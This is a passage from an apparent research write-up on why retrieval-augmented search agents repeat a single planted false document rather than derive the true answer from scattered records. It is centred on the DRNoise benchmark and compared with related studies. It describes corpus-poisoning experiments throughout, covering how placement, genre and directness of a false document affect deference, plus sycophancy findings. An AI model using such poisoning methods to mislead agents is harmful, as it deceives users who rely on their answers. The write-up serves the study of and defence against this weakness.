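# Stated falsehoods and derived truths: why retrieval-augmented systems follow a direct claim over the records that refute it

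## Answers that are stated and answers that must be worked out

A retrieval-augmented system is a language model that searches a collection of documents, such as the open web, a company's files or a set of scientific papers, and uses what it finds to answer questions. In the simplest design, the system sends one query to a search engine, the engine ranks the documents by how well they match the query, and the model writes an answer from the top few. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, calls this design one-shot retrieval. It lets the model use documents outside its training data and lets the user check the answer against them.

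A search agent is a retrieval-augmented system that chooses its own queries, reads the results and decides when to stop. Its later queries depend on its earlier results, so an agent that has found a supplier's code number can search for that code next. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) contrasts this adaptive search with fetching the passages most similar to a query. Under the definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), a system that searches in several rounds is an agent only if the model also controls when, where and how it searches.

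An agent sees very little of the collection at a time. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a test bed of 100,195 documents in which each search returns five results. The agent reads only the first 512 tokens of each result (a token is a word or a piece of one), though the documents average 5,179 words. It then either writes another query or gives its final answer.

### The supplier question

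A document can contain an answer without stating it. Chen and colleagues give the example of asking how many publications an author has when the author's web page lists seven titles but never shows the number 7. Working out the answer is harder when the facts lie in different documents, as they do in every task in *DRNoise* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks for search agents. One task is to find which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and made all three of its March deliveries on time.

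The correct answer is Brindle Components, but no document in the collection states it. A vendor directory assigns the code V-73 to Brindle Components, V-18 to Orison Fabrication and V-44 to Tern Alloy. Other entries give the expiry dates of safety certificates, the vendor for each shipment, and scheduled and actual arrival times. Each of these is a record, meaning a low-level document, such as a ledger entry, log or roster, that gives facts but not the answer to the question. To reach the answer, the agent has to take the code V-73 from the directory, check that the matching certificate was still current on 31 March, find the March shipments that belong to V-73, and compare each arrival time with its schedule. Brindle is a derived answer, one that no single document states and that follows from several records taken together.

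An evidence route is a set of records that suffices to derive the true answer. *DRNoise* supplies two for every task. In the supplier task, the second route starts from an accounts-payable table, in which AC-204 pays Brindle Components and AC-771 pays Orison Fabrication, and continues through payment, certification and gate-punctuality records to the same supplier as the first. *DRNoise* makes the two routes agree by design, so the second gives an agent another way to reach the answer but does not independently confirm it.

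One page from the trade publication ProcurementPulse contradicts these records. It names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions, in wording very close to the question's. The rest of the page is general praise and gives no certificate or arrival time. The false sentence about Orison is a stated claim, meaning a sentence in one document that directly answers the question, whether the answer is true or false.

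The answer "Orison" takes one search and one sentence, while the answer "Brindle" takes roughly ten steps. Six of them concern Brindle itself: matching the name to the code, checking the certificate, finding the shipments that belong to V-73, and making three comparisons of arrivals with schedules. Ruling out Orison and Tern Alloy takes at least two steps each, one to match the name to a code and one to find a test the vendor fails. Some steps may also need their own searches. The directory has an instruction for buyers to cite the vendor code when they handle March shipments, so a query for "Brindle Components" may well miss the arrival log.

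### Refutation and identification

*DRNoise* writes the condition that a supplier v must meet as a conjunction:

P(v) = Cert(v, 31 March 2024) ∧ |S(v)| = 3 ∧ OnTime(s) for every s in S(v)

Here S(v) is the complete set of v's March shipments. A conjunction is easier to refute than to establish. A single late delivery or a lapsed certificate makes P(Orison) false, but P(Brindle) is true only if every part holds, and completeness is the hard part to verify. Three punctual deliveries don't show that every delivery was on time if a fourth, late one is recorded in a log that the agent never opened. The agent also can't infer that no delivery was late because none appears in a snippet, unless some record establishes that the list is complete.

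Naming Brindle as *the* supplier also requires that the other candidates fail. The wording "which supplier" suggests that exactly one qualifies. An agent that relies on this could stop after about six steps, once Brindle has passed every test. If the list of candidates is closed, it could instead stop after about four, once each of the two rivals has failed a test. Ruling out Orison could take as few as two steps.

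The paper defines the two cases formally. Let H be everything the agent has seen so far, and let A(H) be the set of answers that the true records in H still permit. The agent has a refutation when A(H) no longer contains the false answer, and an identification when A(H) has only one member, which must be the true answer. Every identification is therefore also a refutation, but a refutation may leave several answers possible. Suppose exactly one of Brindle, Orison and Tern Alloy qualifies, and the false answer is Orison. A record of a late V-18 shipment rules out Orison, which gives the agent a refutation but leaves Brindle and Tern Alloy. An expired certificate for V-44 then rules out Tern Alloy and identifies Brindle as the answer.

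The calculation of A(H) excludes the trade review because no true record supports the review's claim. Both terms describe the retrieved text as a perfectly careful reader would interpret it, so an agent may have a refutation of Orison in its context and still answer "Orison".

### Measuring the effect of one false document

*DRNoise* runs every task under two conditions. With B for a large background collection, taken from BrowseComp-Plus, E₁ and E₂ for the two evidence routes, and F for the false document, the searchable collections are:

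clean = B ∪ E₁ ∪ E₂
noisy = B ∪ E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ {F}

The question and all the true records stay the same, so an agent that solved the task in the clean condition could in principle solve it again in the noisy one. But adding F can push a record out of the top five, prompt a different next query or end the search early. The experimenters count these changes as part of the effect under study. Among the four models that did well in the clean condition, accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points.

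Accuracy alone does not show what the wrong answers were, so the paper also measures conditional deference. If C is the set of tasks the system solves in the clean condition and D is the set it answers with the planted false value in the noisy condition, conditional deference is |C ∩ D| / |C|.

Suppose a system attempts ten tasks and solves eight of them in the clean condition. In the noisy condition, it gives the planted value on five of those eight, makes a different mistake on one and still solves two. Of the two tasks it failed in the clean condition, it solves one and gives the planted value on the other. Accuracy falls from 80% to 30%, a drop of 50 points, while conditional deference is 5/8, or 62.5%.

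The two figures differ because the drop in accuracy is (5 + 1 − 1)/10. This adds an unrelated mistake to the five planted answers, subtracts a newly solved task, and divides by all ten tasks instead of the eight solved in the clean condition. A second system could also fall from 80% to 30% by running out of searches on five tasks and leaving them unanswered, and its conditional deference would be zero. A weak system that solved only two tasks in the clean condition and gave the planted value on both in the noisy one would drop only 20 points, with a conditional deference of 100%. A system can therefore defer completely and still show a small drop, so ranking systems by the drop will tend to make weak ones look better than they are.

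Conditional deference also has limits. On a yes-or-no question, every valid wrong answer matches the planted value, so the measure cannot distinguish deference from ordinary error. The set C is an imperfect record of what the system can do, because it comes from particular runs and the system's output varies from run to run.

### Three problems that look similar

A system that gives a wrong answer may have failed to find anything true. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) sorts the errors of six agents on BrowseComp-Plus questions into retrieval gaps, where the agent never retrieved a document sufficient for the answer, and utilization gaps, where it retrieved one and still failed. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of the errors for five of the six agents. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of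 their questions correctly when given all the supporting documents, but only 14.58% when it had to search with BM25, a keyword-matching method. Much of the difficulty of ordinary hard questions therefore lies in finding the documents.

Failure to find any true document cannot explain the *DRNoise* results, because GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record on each of the 100 noisy tasks in the run that the paper examines. Incomplete retrieval might still explain them. Liu and Zhu's division assumes documents that are each enough to answer the question, but no record in the supplier task is. An agent that finds only the vendor directory has a true document but is hardly closer to identifying Brindle.

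The effect also resembles a conflict between a document and what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this context-memory conflict from inter-context conflict, in which the documents given to the model contradict one another. The supplier task is an inter-context conflict. The benchmark's writers composed the suppliers' paperwork by hand, so a model should have no prior knowledge of who delivered on time that could help or mislead it.

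Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's opinion, is harder to distinguish from following a stated claim. In the supplier task, the user offers no opinion. However, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, give reason to think that the two behaviours are related. They took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models answered correctly, added a sentence in favour of a wrong option, and varied the sentence's stated source. The models followed the false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user, and the result of a lookup tool was among the most persuasive sources. Whether the model expected the user or only a private grader to see its answer also made little difference, which is hard to explain by a simple wish to please.

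The same paper also examines the internals of two small open models. Setting to zero 1,000 weights that supported agreement with the user also made the models less responsive to outside sources, including when those sources were right. A second selection of weights, made using only claims from reliable sources, shared about a third of the original 1,000. So the mechanisms for agreeing with users and following sources partly overlap, at least in models of that size. A search result is much closer to a lookup tool's output than to a user's opinion, and a model that relies too heavily on such output could follow ProcurementPulse for that reason alone.

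### Three possible explanations

One reason a system may answer "Orison" is that the review contains a sentence that fits the question, while the records contain none. The system may favour text that already looks like an answer. If so, the preference should weaken when another document states the truth just as plainly, and *DRNoise* includes this variation.

Another possible explanation is that the search stops before the system has all the records, because reaching Brindle takes many steps and reaching Orison takes one. The system might weigh the records properly if it had them all, so supplying every record at once should remove most of the effect, even with the false sentence still on the page. The difficulty need not depend on the number of inferential steps, though. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models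 on contradictory documents and classed a conflict as implicit if resolving it took at least two such steps. Of the conflicts about timing, 93.5% were implicit, yet the best model reached 68.0% accuracy. Only 25.4% of the conflicts between chains of reasoning were implicit, and no model exceeded 44.3%. The timing conflicts involved 2.26 pieces of evidence on average and the reasoning conflicts 5.66, so the amount of material to reconcile may matter more than the length of the inference. This is weak evidence at most, because the two groups also differ in subject and origin, and the strongest models tested date from 2025.

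The remaining explanation is that the model is credulous and gives too much weight to whatever it reads. If so, it should still defer somewhat to the false claim even when the truth is stated outright and the model doesn't have to search for it. The explanations are compatible, and each may account for part of the effect. The open question is how much of the deference disappears when the same model is given evidence in a different form or with different accessibility, and how much remains when the truth is as plain as the falsehood.

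## Adding one false document to a searchable archive

The supplier question is one of ten tasks in *DRNoise* that ask for one entity meeting several conditions. The benchmark has 100 tasks in ten families of equal size. It contains 1,650 handwritten records, about 16 or 17 per task, and one false document for each task. Each task was checked to confirm that its records allow only one answer, and that its false document names a different answer and omits the right one. Every document has a neutral identifier, so an agent can't tell from a file name which one is false.

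Each of five models ran in the same agent, a ReAct-style loop that alternates between reasoning and calling a search tool. The model has up to 100 rounds, and its first turn without a search counts as its final answer. A program compares that answer with the true value and the planted one, ignoring differences in capitalization, punctuation and date format.

Each model attempted every task three times in each condition, which makes 3,000 attempts in all. The figures below are averages over the three runs.

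| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Fall (points) | Conditional deference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 70.3 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 87.7 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 81.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 66.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 61.3 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5 went from solving more than 80 tasks to solving one. Variation between runs is much too small to explain these drops, since the largest standard deviation for any accuracy figure is 4.5 points. Accuracy in the clean condition did not reliably predict resistance to the false document. DeepSeek did better than GPT-5.4 in the clean condition but deferred more in the noisy one. MiMo and GPT-5.4 had almost the same clean accuracy but differed by 16 points in conditional deference.

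Nearly all the wrong answers in the noisy condition were the planted value. In the single baseline run of GPT-5.4 that the experimenters used for their follow-up tests, the model solved 81 tasks in the clean condition and 12 in the noisy one. It gave the planted value on 68 of the 69 tasks it lost and made a different error on the other. It also gave the planted value on all 19 tasks that it had failed in the clean condition.

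The two conditions differ only in the false document, so its presence caused the fall. The experiment has no condition with a harmless extra article on the same subject, so it does not measure how much any additional page disrupts a search. But if the false document had merely distracted the agent or crowded out records, the wrong answers should have been spread over other suppliers, dates and names. A harmless page could hardly have led the agent to one particular wrong answer in 68 of the 69 lost tasks.

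Qwen3-32B had the smallest fall because it had solved only about 13 tasks to begin with, and in the noisy condition it gave the planted value on about eight of them. Its conditional deference is also the lowest in the table, but a single task changes that figure by nearly eight points. The figure also covers only tasks that a weak model could solve, which are probably the easier ones. Showing that Qwen3-32B is more robust than GPT-5.4 would require comparing them on the same tasks.

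### Task families and yes-or-no questions

*DRNoise* also breaks the results down by family for one run of each of the four stronger models. Together, these runs give 40 attempts per family in each condition.

| Task family | What the agent must do | Solved, clean (of 40) | Solved, noisy (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered top three | compute and rank candidates | 39 | 12 |
| Yes-or-no verification | check every stated condition | 40 | 8 |
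| All-criteria selection | find the site that meets every constraint | 39 | 7 |
| Entity selection | filter and compare records | 38 | 6 |
| Conflict attribution | find the source of a discrepancy | 35 | 5 |
| Multi-hop join | link entries across tables | 39 | 3 |
| Date selection | find the latest qualifying event | 27 | 3 |
| Text attribute lookup | match an entity to its code name | 38 | 0 |
| Set selection | list every qualifying item | 38 | 0 |
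| Total cost | add up scattered ledger entries | 17 | 0 |

Every family shows a large drop, including those that involve no arithmetic. The drop does not obviously grow with the difficulty of the reasoning. Ranking three candidates seems harder than looking up a code name, yet the agents solved 12 of the ranking tasks and none of the lookups. This is weak evidence against the idea that agents defer simply because the derivation is long. However, ten tasks are too few to rank the families, and 41 of the 44 noisy successes came from GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

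The yes-or-no family, where deference looks the same as ordinary error, could inflate the overall figure, but the baseline run of GPT-5.4 puts a limit on this. It solved all ten yes-or-no tasks in the clean condition and four in the noisy one, so at most six of its 68 deferrals can come from that family. The remaining tasks then give:

conditional deference without yes-or-no tasks ≥ (68 − 6) / (81 − 10) = 62/71 ≈ 87.3%

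This is higher than the 84.0% for all 81 tasks, so the yes-or-no questions, if anything, lowered the overall figure. Some of the other tasks also have few possible answers. In the supplier task, an agent that picked a wrong vendor at random would choose Orison half the time. But GPT-5.4 lost 63 tasks other than the yes-or-no questions and gave the planted value on at least 62 of them, which would be very unlikely if its errors were random.

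### A second agent

MiroFlow, an open-source research agent, divides the work between a main agent and a sub-agent. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, its accuracy fell from 70% to 22%, which shows that the fall does not depend on one agent program. The fall also occurs with keyword search.

MiroFlow's accuracy fell by 48 points, compared with 66 points for the simpler agent with the same model. MiroFlow kept nearly a third of its clean accuracy, while the simpler agent kept about a fifth. This difference may not be due to MiroFlow's design, because the experimenters ran it only once and set different limits on its work. The published comparison also gives only accuracy, so we can't tell how many of MiroFlow's new errors were the planted answer.

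### Does the apparent source matter?

The ProcurementPulse page is a trade review, and most of the planted documents look similarly respectable. In a further test, the experimenters gave GPT-5.4 the same false values in two other genres, an official audit report and an anonymous forum post. With the trade review, the model gave the planted value on 68 of the 81 tasks it had solved in the clean condition (84.0%). It did so on 67 with the audit report (82.7%) and 44 with the forum post (54.3%). Noisy accuracy was 12 out of 100 for both the review and the audit report, and 35 for the forum post.

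The extra authority of an audit report seems to have added nothing, though the equal totals may hide a small effect. The agent's searches returned the audit report on only 94 of the 100 tasks, but returned the review on all of them. If all six misses fell among the 81 tasks, GPT-5.4 deferred on 67 of the 75 where it saw the report, or 89%.

The forum post is harder to interpret because it was both anonymous and hedged. GPT-5.4 may have given it less weight because the author was anonymous or because the claim was less definite. In the second case, the result would depend partly on how directly the document states its answer.

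Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, come closer to separating the effect of the publisher from the effect of the wording. They studied agents that search the web and write long reports on open-ended questions. For each of 100 questions, they chose one false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. They told the model to vary the publisher's standing but keep the quality of the writing the same. They counted a report as adopting the conclusion only if the report endorsed it, not if it merely quoted or rejected it.

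With up to three such documents per run, the agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the publisher had high standing, 57.7% when it had medium standing and 46.2% when it had low standing. These are averages over six pairings of an agent program with a model. The format made a larger difference. Adoption was 61.0% for documents written as research papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social-media posts. The posts were much shorter than the papers, though, so they had less detail as well as less prestige. Taken with the test on GPT-5.4, this suggests that a less prestigious source makes agents less likely to adopt a false claim but doesn't prevent it.

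In the same study, a single false document raised adoption of the false conclusions from zero to 54.7%, and further documents added little. The zero is less impressive than high accuracy without false documents would be, because agents would not reach such conclusions unprompted. One example is that a chemistry program has a new keyword that improves accuracy by at least 17.3%, when no such keyword exists. Many of the conclusions also describe things that do not exist, so an agent may find nothing that contradicts them. The agents in *DRNoise* had records available that refuted the false answer, which makes their deference harder to excuse.

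The agents' models often repeated these documents' false claims when writing a report, even though they could recognise the documents as false when told to check them. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access, including the three used in the agents, all judged it false in such a check.

Among DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, the more capable models were not consistently better at resisting the false conclusion. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scores highest of the three on a general capability index, yet it adopted the false conclusion most often in one agent program, WebThinker, and second most often in the other, DeerFlow. Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, which adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. It was far more sensitive to the publisher than the other systems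 were, and its adoption rate fell to 8% when the publisher had low standing. Neither this study nor *DRNoise* includes a model released after July 2026, so they don't show how the strongest current systems would behave.

### The Synthetic Web

The independent experiment most similar to *DRNoise* uses older models. In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four artificial worlds, each with its own events, organisations and about 20 websites, and filled them with thousands of linked articles. To exclude questions that a model could answer from memory, they removed any that a strong model got right without searching, which left 587.

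In the standard condition, a search returns the ten most relevant articles, and the agent can open any of them in full. In the adversarial condition, the first search also returns an article written to contradict the true answer, which the search tool always puts at the top. The other articles remain available, and the agent can keep searching for up to 100 rounds. The standard condition is not clean in the *DRNoise* sense, because 43% of the websites have low credibility and the worlds already contain false claims. Misinformation may therefore cause some of the errors in the standard condition as well.

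| Model | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the false article first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| o4-mini | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| o1-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each figure is based on 5,870 attempts, ten per question. The results don't show whether the two smallest models can resist false articles, because those models rarely used the search tool and had no accuracy to lose. The other four lost most of their accuracy, despite instructions to be sceptical and compare sources. Shah and Ozgur report accuracy as their main result, so the table does not separate answers that repeated the false article from other new errors.

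The models also had to state their confidence from 0 to 100. In the adversarial condition, confidence stayed high while accuracy fell sharply, and the gap between them widened for every model that seriously attempted the questions. A user could not have relied on low confidence to warn of a wrong answer. In one run that Shah and Ozgur describe, GPT-4o gave the false article's answer with 90% confidence after a single search.

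That run concerned the maximum penalty under an invented law. The true figure is $2.5 million, but the false article gives $8.7 million. Shah and Ozgur intend no single article to contain the complete answer, but in this example at least four articles state the true figure outright. GPT-5 sometimes opened five or six articles, some of them accurate, and still answered $8.7 million.

If many of the questions are like this one, part of the fall occurred on questions where the truth was stated as plainly as the falsehood, and the need to derive an answer can't explain that part. The false article had other advantages. Besides coming first, it describes the $2.5 million figure as a widespread error left over from an earlier draft of the law. An agent that has read this can dismiss every accurate article it opens afterwards as repeating that error. The trade review in the supplier task only names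 Orison and contains no such rebuttal.

### The effect of coming first

Shah and Ozgur tested the false article only as the first search result and left other ranks to future work. They suggest that models anchor on the first result, yet they call the top position a lower bound on vulnerability. This is odd, because a false article probably does the most harm at the top. If so, their figures would overstate the harm from the same article at lower ranks.

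The rank test by Zhu and colleagues suggests that a false document's position in the results would make little difference. They moved the false documents to the front, left them at their relevance ranking, or moved them to the back. Average adoption was 66.2%, 65.5% and 64.5% respectively, and it varied by no more than six points across the three positions for any pairing of program and model. The agents in that test could encounter up to three false documents, so a single one at the bottom of the list might still be adopted less often.

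Timing had a much larger effect, the opposite of what anchoring on early material would predict. Adoption averaged 40.5% when the false documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they could appear in later ones, and 85.5% when they appeared only at the end of the last set of results before the agent wrote its report. An agent that sees a false document early has time to find something better. These results come from agents writing long reports, and an agent that answers a short question after one search doesn't have that time. Both experiments are compatible with a model that relies heavily on whatever it has read by the time it stops searching.

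### How people did on the same questions

To check that the questions were still answerable, Shah and Ozgur gave 50 of them, all from one world, to people who used the same search tool as the models. The participants scored 98% in the standard condition and 93% in the adversarial one. They did not know which condition they were in, and the order of the conditions varied.

These scores are less reliable than they look. Each question appears in both conditions, apparently for the same person, so on about half of the adversarial trials the participant may have remembered an answer found earlier. The published description must also omit some detail of the scoring, because 93% of 50 answers is not a whole number. Still, the result is good enough to support Shah and Ozgur's claim, which is only that the questions can be solved by ordinary comparison of sources. At GPT-5's accuracy, a person would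 have answered about nine of the 50 correctly.

### Misleading posts that nobody planted

All of these experiments use falsehoods made for the purpose. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGuard, a benchmark that instead uses ordinary Reddit posts. It combines 16,331 posts with 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already assessed. The model must classify each claim as true or false.

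All eight models were less accurate with retrieved posts than from memory alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 70.1% with one retrieved post and to 68.6% with five. When it received only posts labelled as misleading, its accuracy fell to 36.0%, well below chance.

The last figure is partly circular because Zeng and colleagues call a post misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading it, which selects for posts that fool a language model. The smaller drops with ordinary retrieval are better evidence that naturally occurring posts do harm, though the models in this test did not choose their own searches and could often have learned the answer during training.

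Four people also judged 64 of the claims, first without the posts and then with them. The two with only a basic knowledge of politics became more accurate with the posts, while the models became less accurate. The other two, who had doctoral-level training in neighbouring fields, did about equally well either way. The comparison favours the people because the misleading posts were chosen for their effect on GPT-4, not on human readers.

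RAGuard's misleading posts rarely contain an outright falsehood. Some express an opinion that the model treats as a fact, and others describe a different period from the one in the claim. A document can therefore mislead a model without containing a false sentence that directly answers the question.

### Falsehood and directness arrive together

In *DRNoise*, the only false document in a task is also the only one that states an answer. It is polished prose among ledger entries and logs, so either its directness or its polish could attract the agent. *The Synthetic Web* also ranks the false document first in the search results. The documents Zhu and colleagues used state the false conclusion so plainly that even the search preview may reveal it.

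If an agent accepted any document that directly answered the question and looked no further, it would score well in the clean condition of *DRNoise*, where no such document exists and it has to work from the records. It would fail almost completely in the noisy condition, where the planted document gives a false answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash's results were very close to this pattern. Such an agent would accept a true answer just as readily. If the planted sentence had been true, the same habit would have produced the right answer in one search, and it would save a good deal of work in a collection where most direct statements are accurate.

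An agent that weighs every document but gives too much credit to confident prose would produce the same table. The two agents would behave differently if the collection also contained a plain statement of the truth. The earlier agent might accept whichever statement it found first, while the agent that weighs every document would have to choose between two confident statements, one of them supported by the records.

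## What changes when the truth is also stated directly

*DRNoise* includes a direct-true condition, in which a secondary report that states the true answer replaces one of the two evidence routes. The false document stays in the collection. In the supplier task, for instance, a search could return one article that names Orison Fabrication and another that names Brindle Components. An agent could still check these claims against one full set of directories, certificates and arrival times.

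The experimenters generated each true report independently, with its own fictional outlet and in one of six genres: a regional news brief, an analyst note, a data-portal profile, a trade bulletin, a market-review digest or a records-aggregator entry. They verified that each report states the true value and never the false one. The false documents likewise omit the true value, so neither statement rebuts the other. In Shah and Ozgur's example, by contrast, the false article does rebut the true statement.

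Only GPT-5.4 was tested this way, and only once, so the result should be compared with its single baseline run rather than its three-run averages. With the true reports in the collection, it solved 63 tasks, up from 12 in the noisy baseline. Of the 81 tasks it had solved in the clean condition, it gave the planted value on 29, down from 68, so conditional deference fell from 84.0% to 35.8%.

The 51-point rise is too large to be explained by ordinary variation between runs, since GPT-5.4's noisy accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over three runs. But many failures remain. On 29 tasks that GPT-5.4 had already shown it could solve, the model still submitted the falsehood, even though the collection stated the right answer directly and held a full set of records that agreed with it.

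### How much of the effect disappears

The structural share is the part of the effect that disappears when the form or accessibility of the evidence changes while the model stays the same. *DRNoise* gives the counts for the direct-true test but does not calculate this share. The percentages in this table are calculated here from those counts, and the third row also depends on an assumption that the experiment did not test.

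| What the calculation counts | Without the true reports | With the true reports | Share that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted answers on the 81 tasks solved in the clean condition | 68 | 29 | 57% |
| Points of accuracy lost, measured from 81 | 69 | 18 | 74% |
| Points lost, if stated truths alone would bring accuracy to 100 | 69 | 37 | 46% |
| Unsolved tasks among the same 81 | 69 | 29 to 37 | 46% to 58% |
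| Planted answers on all 100 tasks | 87 | 29 to 37 | 57% to 67% |

The 57% in the first row is the most direct measure of the error under study, because it is based on planted answers on tasks the model could otherwise solve. Using the three-run average for conditional deference, 80.4%, as the baseline would give 55%, so the choice of baseline makes little difference.

The 74% figure overstates the recovery. Accuracy recovered 51 of the 69 lost points, but some of those points come from tasks that GPT-5.4 had failed even in the clean condition. It gave the planted value on 29 of the 81 tasks it had solved in that condition, so it solved at most 52 of them. Since it solved 63 tasks altogether, at least 11 of its correct answers must come from the 19 it had failed.

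Ten of those 19 tasks ask for a total cost, and GPT-5.4 had solved no tasks of that kind by searching the ledgers. Only nine tasks are of other kinds, so at least two of the 11 successes must be cost tasks. When a report gives the total, the model can look it up instead of doing a long addition. This helps, but it doesn't undo any damage from the falsehood.

The ranges in the fourth row exclude those 19 tasks. If GPT-5.4 solved all 19 with the true reports, it solved 44 of the other 81. If it solved only 11, it solved 52 of the 81. It had solved 12 of the 81 before, so it recovered between 32 and 40 of the 69 lost tasks, net of any new losses. The fifth row is also a range because eight of the wrong answers in the direct-true condition could be either planted values or other errors.

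Measuring the damage properly would require two collections that both contain the true report, one with the false document and one without it. Let R be the accuracy without the false document, out of 100. The falsehood then costs R − 63 points where it used to cost 69, and the share that disappears is:

structural share = (69 − (R − 63)) / 69 = (132 − R) / 69

The experimenters did not measure R. If it were 100, the true reports would have removed 46% of the damage, cutting it from 69 points to 37. At R = 90 the share is 61%, and at R = 81 it is 74%. The 74% figure is therefore right only if stating the truth plainly brings no gain in a collection without a falsehood. That is hard to believe, since GPT-5.4 solved at least 11 new tasks even with the falsehood present. If it also kept the 81 tasks it could solve from the records, R would be at least 92 and the share at most 58%. It is therefore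 fair to say that the true reports removed about half of the damage, but not three quarters.

### Choosing between two stated claims

An agent that ignored the records and picked one of the two stated claims at random would give the planted value half the time. GPT-5.4 gave it on 35.8% of the 81 tasks. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 26% to 47%, so the model probably did better than chance. However, the interval treats the tasks as independent, and tasks in the same family resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

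GPT-5.4 may have checked the records no more often than before. Suppose it still avoided the planted value on the 13 tasks where it had done so in the baseline run, and on the other 68 it chose between the true and false statements at random, with equal probability. It would then give the planted value on about 34 of the 81 tasks, or 42%, which lies inside the interval.

The result would also fit an agent that accepts the first direct statement it finds, if the true report came first about 64% of the time. The paper doesn't report the order of the two documents or the number of tasks on which the agent saw both.

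The 35.8% figure may overstate how often GPT-5.4 chooses the falsehood after reading both statements, because some searches may have missed the true report. Searches missed the audit-report version of the false document on 6% of tasks. If they missed the true report equally often, and GPT-5.4 deferred to the falsehood at the earlier rate of 84% on those tasks, its deference rate after reading both statements would be about 33%. If they missed the true report on one task in five, that rate would be about 24%.

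GPT-5.4's remaining deference to the false statement looks more like a failure to settle a disagreement than a preference for false statements over true ones. The failure is still serious, because the collection contained all the evidence needed to settle the disagreement.

### What the swap changes at once

The swap replaces an average of about eight records per task with one document. The truth is now stated directly instead of having to be derived. That is the change of interest, but at least four other things change with it.

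When the truth is also stated directly, there are two stated claims, one false and one true, instead of only the false one. An agent that picks among direct statements at random would then answer correctly more often, even if it used the evidence no better.

A report written to state the answer also tends to share the question's words, so a search for those words is more likely to return the report than to return an arrival log. GPT-5.4 may have done better because it found the truth sooner rather than because it gave more weight to a stated truth.

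Stating the truth directly also makes the conflict easier to see. When ProcurementPulse is the only source that answers the question, the agent has to work through certificates or arrival times to find a contradiction. When two articles name different suppliers, the contradiction is obvious, and this may prompt the agent to look further. This could be tested by replacing the true report with a second false document that names Tern Alloy. If the agent then answered "Orison" just as rarely as it does with the true report, the truth of the added statement would explain little of the reduction in "Orison" answers.

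The loss of a route probably works in the other direction. GPT-5.4 may have solved some of the 81 tasks in the clean condition using records that the swap removes, which would make it harder to check the two statements against each other. With both routes in place, deference might well be lower than 35.8%. However, the swap also leaves fewer records competing for the five places in each list of results, which makes both articles easier to find. Adding the true report to the ordinary noisy collection without removing anything would avoid the problem.

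Genre may also have an effect. GPT-5.4 deferred less to a hedged forum post than to a trade review, so it may give a data-portal profile more or less weight than the trade review that the profile contradicts. The published results don't break down the 29 remaining adoptions by the genre of the true report.

### All the records at once

*DRNoise* also tests a full-context condition, which leaves the truth unstated but removes the need to search by giving the model all of a task's records at once. GPT-5.4 solved all 100 tasks this way. When the experimenters added the false document to the records, the model solved 91, gave the planted value on eight and made a different error on one.

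The perfect score without the falsehood shows that GPT-5.4 can do every derivation in the benchmark. As a search agent in the clean condition, it had failed 19 tasks, including all ten cost totals, but it solved all of them when given the ledgers. The length of the derivation therefore can't explain its failures, except by requiring more searches.

With the falsehood present, GPT-5.4 loses 69 points when it has to search and 9 when it has the full context, so the loss is 87% smaller. Planted answers fall from 68 to 8, or by 88%, though the first count is out of the 81 tasks solved in the clean search condition and the second is out of the 100 solved in the clean full-context condition.

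One might suspect that the 91 successes are mostly easy tasks and that the 68 tasks on which the falsehood misled the search agent remain hard. The totals rule this out. GPT-5.4 failed only nine tasks in the full-context condition with the falsehood present. Even if all nine were among the 68, it would still have solved the other 59. The paper states this as a bound on the overlap between two sets. Let J be the 68 misled tasks and O the 91 tasks solved with full context:

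68 + 91 − 100 = 59 ≤ |J ∩ O| ≤ 68

So GPT-5.4 solved at least 87% of the tasks on which it had earlier followed the falsehood, with the same false document still in its context. This lower bound follows from the task counts alone. The paper doesn't report the task-by-task comparison needed to calculate the exact share.

This test also changes several things at once. It removes the ranking of results, the large background collection and the decision about when to stop searching. The model gets both routes in full, so the false document is one of about 18 instead of one of five search results. The supplied documents can also reasonably be treated as complete, whereas a search may have missed another log. *DRNoise* warns that the test doesn't isolate the share of failures due to stopping early.

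The eight remaining adoptions are important because the model gave the false answer even though its context contained a refutation from the start. This rate of 8 in 100 (Wilson interval about 4% to 15%) is the best estimate in the benchmark of how often GPT-5.4 follows the falsehood when it doesn't have to find any evidence itself. It is well above zero but far below the model's 84% rate as a search agent.

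### Shares that add up to more than the whole

Stating the truth removed about 57% of the planted answers, and supplying all the records removed about 88%. These add up to 145%, so the two effects must overlap on many tasks.

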